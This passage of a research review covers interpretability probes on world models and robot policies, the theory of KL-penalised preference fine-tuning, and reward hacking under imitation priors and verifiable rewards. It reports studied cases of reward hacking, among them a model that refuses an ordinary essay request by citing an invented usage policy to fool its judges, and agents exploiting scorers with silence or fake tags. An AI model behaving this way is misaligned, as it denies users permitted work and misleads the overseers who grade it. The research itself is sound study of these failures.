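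Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. Harder pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban edits, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, and a strong enough push in almost any direction would change the predictions. The measure also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way, whereas Bush and colleagues had specified the route in advance.

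### What a successful linear probe proves

A linear probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing about the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) build on the known result that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function. To test how many features are needed, they ran a simulation that passed two hidden numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained and its weights were random.

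Their main remedy is to run the prediction backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the concepts z from the activations f. The reverse test predicts the activations from the concepts and measures how much of their variation it accounts for:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖²

Here W and μ are the best-fitting linear map and offset, and E is the average over inputs. With 1,024 units, the ordinary probe was near perfect on every network. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.78 for a trained one. It rose to 0.99 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. So even two trained networks with near-perfect scores on an ordinary probe can be organised differently.

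Kutluozen and colleagues add two tests. The first checks whether the concepts account for the directions in which the activations vary most. The second trains a probe on images in one visual style and tests it on images in another. On these tests, six pretrained vision transformers showed more structure than random features would, but much less than a network organised mainly around the probed factors would.

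A concept with a low reverse score can still matter for safety. An agent's representation of whether someone is watching might account for a tiny part of its activations and still determine what it does. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that a concept stored faithfully along a curve would score low, because all their tests are linear. For someone building a monitor, the change of conditions is the most useful of the three tests, since a monitor has to work in situations its training data did not include.

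The game studies hold up fairly well against this criticism. Zhang's probes failed to find the ball in a randomly initialised model, so random features can't explain their success on the trained model. Bush and colleagues went further by showing that the decoded concepts control what the agent does.

### A video encoder with nothing to look at

IRIS and DIAMOND produce frames, so a person can at least look at what they predict. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder to turn its predicted features into a picture. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, points out that a decoder or language model attached afterwards might produce a fluent description of the scene from its own knowledge, and no one could tell how much of it came from V-JEPA 2.

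Liu instead sorted the encoder's features into eight clusters, without using labels or changing the encoder, and compared how often each cluster appeared in 48 short clips of five human activities. Every activity had the same dominant cluster. Nearly all archery clips fell into it, while about 10% of bowling clips fell into a second one. The clearest contrast was between archery and marching, with about 30% of marching clips falling outside the dominant cluster. Liu takes this as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents rhythm and timing more strongly than shape.

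The evidence is too thin for that. There were at most ten clips per activity, so 10% is about one clip. Liu reports a p-value of about 0.0001 for archery against bowling, but a difference of that size would need more than a hundred separate clips per activity to reach that significance. The activities also differ in background, with archery outdoors and bowling indoors. A cluster number has no meaning of its own, as Liu acknowledges, so someone would still have to find out what the clips in a cluster have in common.

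Another option is to train the world model so that its features are easier to tell apart. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) did this in *LpWM*, using a planner from the same general family as V-JEPA 2-AC. Their training objective pushes many features to exactly zero for any given image, much as a sparse autoencoder does, but in the planner's own representation. In a simulated environment divided into zones, the list of active features identified the agent's current zone as accurately as the full set of values did. The sizes of the active features were better for finding the agent's position within that zone.

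On a simulated pushing task, sparse features improved planning success by up to 57% when the predictor was of medium complexity, and made little difference with the most powerful predictors. Developers are more likely to adopt a readable design if it does not make planning worse, and sparse features did not. But Kuang and colleagues could recognise the zones in the features only because they already knew where the zones were.

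### Robot models that kept their language

Researchers have tried interpretability tools on vision-language-action models more than on any other kind of robot controller. These models usually keep a transformer and a language backbone, so experiments on them reveal much more about what happens when the output changes from words to movements than about what happens when the architecture changes.

The language backbone still helps with labelling. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) treats that vector as if it were the network's final output and checks which words it would make more likely. It counts a neuron as interpretable if at least four of the top 30 words share a pattern. Such neurons were about as common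 after robot training as before, although the trained model outputs only motor commands.

Häon and colleagues then picked groups of neurons whose words suggested "slow", "fast", "low" or "high" and fixed their activity at a chosen level. In simulation, the "fast" groups moved the hand of a robot running the model OpenVLA 28% further on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm controlled by the model π0-FAST, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers compared the commands the steered versions would have given. Adding the matching word to the robot's instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

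Sparse autoencoders have had more trouble. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. The reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variation, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero or nearly zero in three of the four layers tested, and to 35% in the other. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong step, and errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5, a newer model that outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate above 95% in every layer tested.

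*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem with π0.5. After the model's activations were averaged over the 50 positions that encode a movement, its success rate fell from 81% to 3%, even though the autoencoder rebuilt the averages accurately. A language-model researcher might accept a reconstruction with a few per cent of error, but the only reliable check for a robot is to let it attempt the task.

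Grant and colleagues also used linear probes on five vision-language-action models and identified the type of instruction each model had received with over 99% accuracy. But when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Detecting an instruction inside the network therefore does not show that the robot will obey it. Kale and colleagues found the same gap between what probes detect and what the model does in hybrid language models.

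### Features nobody has a name for

Probes need labelled examples, and someone has to name a sparse autoencoder's features after training. For language models, this usually means asking another language model to describe the passages that activate each feature. The studies above got their labels from other sources: a recorded game, the console's memory, zones drawn by the experimenters, and the vocabulary of a language backbone. A planner trained on ordinary video has no such source. It might track how a cloth is about to fold, or rely on an advantage in a game that no player has ever described. Researchers must be able to specify a concept before they can test whether a network represents it. Bush and colleagues note that earlier concept studies of game-playing networks, including work on DeepMind's AlphaZero, mostly tested for specific concepts in this way.

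Jin and colleagues developed a way to choose features without naming them. Their procedure uses what the robot does as the reference:

1. A program finds the moments when the path of the robot's hand changes, by looking for the fewest points that still reproduce the path when joined by straight lines.
2. It groups similar moments within a task, using the camera images, the state of the hand and gripper, and how far the task has progressed. Typical groups are grasping and releasing.
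3. It scores each feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls at those moments.
4. The researchers silence the top features one at a time and let the robot attempt the task.

The table gives success rates in per cent after silencing one feature, averaged over the top features of each ranking. "Most active" means most active over the whole task.

| Part of the model | No edit | Tied to events | Most active | Random |
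|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, language backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5, movement part, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

On OpenVLA, the procedure picked out something useful, since the features tied to events mattered more than those that were just very active. It had no such advantage on π0.5, where silencing one feature in the backbone did almost nothing, while nearly any highly ranked feature in the movement part was essential. Smaller edits were more informative than silencing. Amplifying either of two features in the movement part by half made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher, and it still completed every trial. The ranking had missed one of the two, which came from the random sample.

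Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their procedure shows when a feature is active and what goes wrong without it, but several meanings can fit that description. The procedure also misses events that leave the hand's path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the last layers of its movement part while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements followed the recorded task. The figure was lower for some other models, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. The copied activations could have encoded either an object to pick up or a place to go. To find out which, the researchers repeated the test on a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the hand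 went to the old position and closed on empty air or the wrong block. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position.

A researcher who saw those activations whenever the robot reached for a toy could easily have labelled them "toy". That label would have fit every recording from the training data, where the toy was always in its usual place, but moving the toy showed that it was wrong. The same approach could work for a feature that has no name. Researchers would state when the feature should be active and what should happen if someone amplifies it, then create situations in which rival explanations predict different results. This is slow because every test needs a fresh run of the robot or the simulator, and a large autoencoder has tens of thousands of features.

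Strategic concepts are harder, because there may be no object to move and no visible event to tie them to. The Sokoban study offers a partial solution. Its probes were trained to predict what the agent would later do to each square, using labels taken from the record of what it did. Researchers could similarly train a probe to predict whether an agent will later disable a sensor, without having a word for the strategy behind it. They would need recordings in which some agent had disabled a sensor, and they would have to think of checking for that behavior.

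## Why does preference fine-tuning need a pretrained imitation model?

Preference fine-tuning uses a pretrained model as a safeguard. A penalty in training keeps the new model close to the pretrained one, so its output stays close to what a person might have written. Learning what people prefer doesn't require such a model, since in 2017 researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents that started with random weights. The safeguard has gaps, some of which remain even when the pretrained model is very good.

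### The objective and its solution

In the usual version of preference fine-tuning, the developer first trains a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer and gives every answer y a score r(y). Reinforcement learning then trains the model on these scores, and the penalty limits how far its output probabilities π may move from a base policy π₀, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. Training looks for the π that maximises

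J(π) = ∑ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

KL(π‖π₀) = ∑ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first term of J is the average reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are rare under π₀. It is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If π always gives an answer that π₀ gives once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. J subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

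Developers add the penalty because reward models make mistakes, and training pushes the language model toward outputs that are mistakenly scored highly. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training without doing what the designers wanted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions an agent that got a high score in a racing game without ever completing the course.

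The best policy has a simple formula. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we include a multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is a maximum, we can use the formula for π* to rewrite the objective as J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The divergence is never negative, so every other policy scores lower. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

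An answer that has zero probability under the base policy π₀ still has zero probability after fine-tuning, however high its reward. The probability of any other answer depends on both π₀ and the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under π₀, their relative probability after training depends only on the reward. If the reward model ranks them in the wrong order, the trained model will too.

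### Pretraining as a prior belief

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the new evidence and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the best way to understand the method. The pretrained model is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model approximates the posterior.

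Suppose r(y) is the log probability that a text y is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training changes how often the model writes each text only as much as the evidence about offensiveness requires.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward model. Researchers have seen milder versions in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where training on reward alone made outputs less fluent and more repetitive. Some methods that train towards a target distribution without maximising a reward perform about as well as penalised reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works more because it stays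 close to a sensible distribution than because it maximises reward.

The equivalence to a Bayesian update is exact, but it doesn't make the fine-tuned model safe. A Bayesian update goes wrong if the evidence is misleading, and here the evidence is the score from an imperfect reward model. The pretrained model, which serves as the prior, can compensate only where it already gives the bad answers a low probability.

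### An exploit among three answers

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. A is a good answer with a reward of 1, and B is a poor one with a reward of 0. C is an exploit, a worthless text that the reward model scores at 5. The table gives each answer's probability under the best policy, calculated from the formula for π*.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model before training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
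| Pretrained base, β = 1 | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Uniform base, β = 1 | 2% | 1% | 98% |
| Pretrained base, β = 0.5 | 17% | 1% | 82% |

With the pretrained base and β = 1, training does roughly what the developer wanted. The good answer becomes more common and the poor one less common. The exploit becomes 68 times as likely but is still fairly rare. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds were 600 to 1 in favour of A over C. C's reward is 4 higher, which multiplies its odds by e⁴, about 55, so A is still ahead by 11 to 1.

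Halving β squares that factor to about 2,981, which puts C ahead by 5 to 1. The exploit has more than half of the probability once β falls below about 0.61. A developer who wants training to have a stronger effect has to lower β, usually without knowing how much the reward model overrates the outputs it misjudges most.

The uniform base gives each answer a probability of one third, so it has nothing against C. For a uniform policy u over N possible answers, the divergence becomes

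KL(π‖u) = log N − H(π), where H(π) = −∑ π(y) log π(y).

H is the entropy of π, which measures how evenly π spreads its probability. Since log N is constant, the penalty is now equivalent to an entropy bonus. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used such bonuses to make agents try different actions, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) treats them as a special case of the KL penalty. An entropy bonus favours variety of any kind and contains no information about what people do.

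A uniform base would be far worse for real text than in the example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A world-model planner has a similar base. V-JEPA 2-AC's starting bell curves are centred on no movement, so a KL penalty towards them would favour small movements. These may do less damage, but a small movement can still press the wrong button.

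### Finding good answers in the first place

The pretrained model has another use, which has nothing to do with keeping exploits rare. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the system sometimes produces. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this for algorithms that learn by sampling answers from a model and asking for their rewards. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the best policy and the base policy:

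C_cov = max π*(y)/π₀(y)

Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must be at least on the order of the smaller of C_cov and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. If the best policy relies on a proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts, the algorithm may need about a million samples. It can need far fewer reward judgments if it requests them only for informative answers, but it still has to generate the samples. The result covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer, so they offer it as a starting point for theory about full networks.

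A network with random weights would almost never write a valid proof. But an agent can start with random weights and improve step by step in tasks where random behaviour sometimes earns a little reward.

### Human comparisons with no pretrained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. Their policies started with random weights. The people giving feedback watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A reward model learned to predict the choices by the formula

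P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. While people compared more clips, the agent trained on the current reward model and produced new behaviour for them to judge. Developers of language models later took over the same basic method.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
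| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear progress on most games, often short of training on the true score |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Staying level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Level for much of the time, confused by changes in the background |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, and nobody had to write a formula for a good one. In ordinary Enduro, training on human feedback even worked better than training a standard algorithm on the game's own score. Random driving rarely passes another car, so the score gave that algorithm little to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards passing. Each result with real people comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the method clearly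 worked without a pretrained imitation model.

How much raters depend on a pretrained model varies with the kind of output they judge. Christiano and colleagues began with clips of untrained agents, and people could still tell which of two flailing robots was doing slightly better. Nobody could do the same with two random strings of tokens from an untrained language model.

Some things did go wrong:

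- On the game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.
- Training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one.
- When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

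The Pong agent hacked its reward, and it had no human-like base policy to limit this. In the robot tasks, the training algorithm restricted how far the policy could move in one update, but it measured that distance from the agent's own recent behaviour. The algorithm also included an entropy bonus. Neither the restriction nor the bonus could have given the agent the information that people play Pong to win.

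Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that people could mark down each new exploit after it appeared. This does some of the work of a prior, but a pretrained base makes many exploits rare before anyone has seen them. With fresh comparisons alone, training can remove an exploit only after the agent has tried it and a person has recognised it in a short clip. That delay is harmless when the exploit is an endless volley, but an agent acting outside a simulator may do unacceptable harm the first time. Ineffable Intelligence's planned "superlearner", which would start without pretraining, could use comparisons of this kind but not a penalty for departing from human behaviour.

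### A base policy that only approximates people

The pretrained model that developers use as a base policy is a network that predicts what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a fine-tuned policy close to this kind of model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to what people would actually do.

Suppose a trusted operator never opens a certain valve. A predictor trained on the operator's record can't rule this out, so it gives the action a probability of one in a million, which is an excellent prediction of the operator's behaviour. An agent that opens the valve once in a million times has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the operator, who never opens it. If opening the valve earns reward, reinforcement learning can then make the action more common.

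Their main theorem applies this to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable explanation of the human record, with more weight on shorter ones. The theorem shows that after something happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward with only a small total divergence from the imitator, no matter how safe the human demonstrators were. The limit on this divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest programs that describe the reward function and the new event, and not on how long the agent runs.

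The proof constructs a rival for every explanation of human behaviour:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and after that predicts actions that maximise the reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
4. The event has never happened, so no data can count against the second program, and it keeps its share of the weight.
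5. Once the event happens, the agent can follow the second program. It pays for this only once.

If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to people now starting to maximise the reward. Switching to that behaviour adds at most about 14 nats to the agent's total KL divergence from the imitator. If a developer allows even 0.01 nats per token, the total allowance reaches 14 nats after 1,400 tokens.

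The number of recorded human actions does not appear in the limit, even though more imitation data should make the predictor more accurate. More data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the program length for the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, including log t and log log t, where t is the length of the record. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous driving datasets.

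The theorem shows that a bad policy with a small divergence exists, but not that training will find it. The ideal imitator is impossible to run, and nobody has measured Δ for a real network. Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to test whether a real model has a similar weakness.

Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent with Mixtral as its base policy wrote the teacher's. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. By design, the agent's policy could not diverge from the base policy by more than a fixed total over the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

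The agents allowed 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral and scored at 0.5. A 256-token conversation had room for many empty replies, and these agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The agents allowed 10 nats used almost all of them on the same strategy, with moderate success. The first few empty replies used most of the nats. After a run of them, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing used very few nats.

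Behaviour that diverges from the base policy by 10 nats is roughly what that policy would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral had learned from. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the teacher played by plain Mixtral over the 10-nat agents in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat agents in 89%.

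The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, for a small penalty. It doesn't show that policies with nearly the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and the reward was crude. Byrnes could accept all of this, because he credits imitation for the fairly sensible behaviour of language models, and the agent's bad behaviour came from the reinforcement learning.

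### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives:

ν_α(a) = min ν(a) over all explanations ν in the plausible set

The number α determines how large the set of explanations is. If three explanations give "open the valve" the probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0, an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them, weighted by plausibility, while the pessimistic one uses the lowest, 0. When explanations disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1 across all actions. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do.

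As long as the true explanation μ is in the set, ν_α(a) is at most the probability that the person would do a. The divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so any limit on the first also limits the second. With a small enough α, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability. The need for help should also fade, since the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite.

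This repairs the theory but has serious practical drawbacks. If the plausible explanations disagree about everything, the agent can't act on its own at all. The exact method, like the ideal imitator, is impossible to run. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they wouldn't trust such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the proposal on a large model.

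The idea needs a record of what trusted people did, but in principle that record could be demonstrations of arm movements rather than text. A vision-language-action model has such a record, unlike an agent that learns only from its own trials.

### Rare and extreme reward errors

Cohen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the base policy. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail even with a perfect base policy if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than every exponential function. Earthquake losses and share price movements are often heavy-tailed, while human height is not. Kwa and colleagues write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

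If the rewards of the base policy's answers are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build one, a policy takes the answers with rewards above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward. The cost is roughly

(c/t) log(1 / P(U > t)),

and for heavy tails it shrinks to zero as t grows.

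Suppose that a reward above t has probability 1/t³ under the base policy. An agent that raises the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.02 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^−t, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the agent behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time and gets enormous rewards the rest of the time. If errors in the reward model caused those rewards, the agent's answers are no better on average than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

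The result is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If they are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the best policy's true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. For example, if the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, and those errors vary enough, the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for still higher scores doesn't bring better answers.

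Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also used an attack method to search for texts with extreme scores. The best text it found was so unlikely that using it in 1% of answers would have increased KL divergence by more than 13 nats while raising average reward by less than 0.03, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart.

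The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the reward's errors are light-tailed. Earlier work had found that too much training against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and true value are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference fine-tuning has worked as well as it has.

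Future agents may be more exposed to catastrophic Goodhart than chat models if their rewards come from measurements of the world, as Silver and Sutton propose. A trading agent's profit, for example, is heavy-tailed. Its developers could rule this out by capping the reward, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Replacing the KL penalty

The most direct reply to Kwa and colleagues changes the measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α (a different quantity from Cohen's α):

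D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log ∑ π₀(y) (π(y)/π₀(y))^α

As α approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. For larger values, the ratio is raised to a power, so the divergence increases sharply when a nearly impossible answer becomes just rare. For the agent with the tail of 1/t³, the divergence is 0.02 nats under KL but about 14 nats at α = 2. The best policy at α = 2 is proportional to π₀(y) times the amount by which r(y) exceeds a threshold, so a huge reward counts in proportion to its size instead of exponentially, as it does under KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that the possible gain in average reward is then finite for any fixed divergence. Their theorem allows heavy tails, but not tails as heavy as a power law such as 1/t³.

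They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. A larger reward model, not used in training, rated the results. With the KL penalty, its ratings rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the ratings usually rose and levelled off. Both the tails and the judge were artificial, so the experiment tests the mechanism but doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

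Instead of using reinforcement learning, developers can also sample n answers from the base model and return the one with the highest reward. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. In the three-answer example, the exploit would be returned 1.6% of the time with 16 samples, but 63% of the time with 1,000. Other researchers have changed the reward model instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that fine-tuning needed no KL penalty when the reward model was trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, although the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model.

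A Rényi penalty does not solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues found. In their proof, the imitator's probability for the harmful sequence of actions is always at least 2^−Δ times the agent's. The ratio π/π₀ therefore never exceeds 2^Δ, and the Rényi divergence of any order stays within the same limit of Δ bits. To rule out the harmful policy, developers would have to change the imitator or the reward.

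## What happens as reinforcement learning outweighs imitation?

Developers now also train language models with rewards for correct answers, and they often leave out the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its pretrained version during preference fine-tuning. Such training can move a model away from human-like behaviour. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the penalty helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending largely on how easily the model could exploit flaws in its reward. Steven Byrnes sees a larger danger if training continues to move away from imitation. He argues that today's models are mostly benign because they imitate people, so there is less reason to trust a system that relies less on imitation.

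### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program decides whether an answer is right. It compares the solution to a mathematics problem with a known result, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

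1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. The program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It may add a reward for following a required format.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.
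5. If the developer uses a KL penalty with weight β, it pulls the model back towards its starting point.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all eight wrong 99% of the time, so the method still relies on pretraining to make correct answers reasonably common.

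The penalty that keeps a model close to its base has become optional. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the model move further from its base. The developers of Kimi kept it because it makes training more stable.

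### Experiments with and without the penalty

Liao and colleagues trained a model that takes video and text to answer questions about rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a penalty with a weight of β = 0.0001 prevented this. By the formula for the best policy, such a small weight lets a reward of 1 multiply the odds of an answer by at least e^10,000, so the penalty can't have kept the final model close to human behaviour. It more likely steadied the updates during training. It also didn't stop reward hacking. When the task required the model to write down its observations before answering, the model sometimes skipped this step. When the researchers then rewarded longer outputs, it added extra formatting tags.

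A penalty can also be too strong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. The base model gave the right answer 44% of the time. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training without a penalty raised accuracy to 98%, but training with a penalty of β = 0.3 raised it only to 82%. At that weight, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by only 28, so if the base model gives the right answer to a problem 1% of the time, the best policy under this penalty gives it about 22% of the time. The penalty also preserved the base model's ratio of right to wrong answers among those the checker accepted, whereas training without it made the wrong ones rarer.

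Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no answer that a program can check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the judge for such tasks. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to copy the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of quality. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the smaller judge's scores, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. They found similar reward hacking at every weight, with the Llama model learning to score well with the judge used in training but not with the larger one.

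When the judges reasoned before giving a score, the larger model's ratings rose too, because Llama had learned to fool both it and the judges. Asked for a 350-word essay on changing one's habits, Llama refused, cited an invented usage policy that banned such essays, and said its refusal was correct. gpt-oss-120b gave this response 9 out of 9. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, where the small Llama model scored about 90% and came third of 30. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty in these runs.

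Ackermann and colleagues varied the reward and the penalty on the same school mathematics problems. One reward came from a program that compared answers, and the other from a small language model that was given the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Weak judge, 0.5B | Weak judge, 1.5B |
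|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty had few checking errors to guard against. It lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing, perhaps because the smaller model started from a worse base. With the weak judge, the larger model collapsed to 1.9% without the penalty and reached 55.5% with it. In the smaller model, training without the penalty produced outputs full of brackets and made-up web-page tags, which the judge rewarded. A pretrained model rarely writes such things, so a penalty for moving away from its distribution discourages them.

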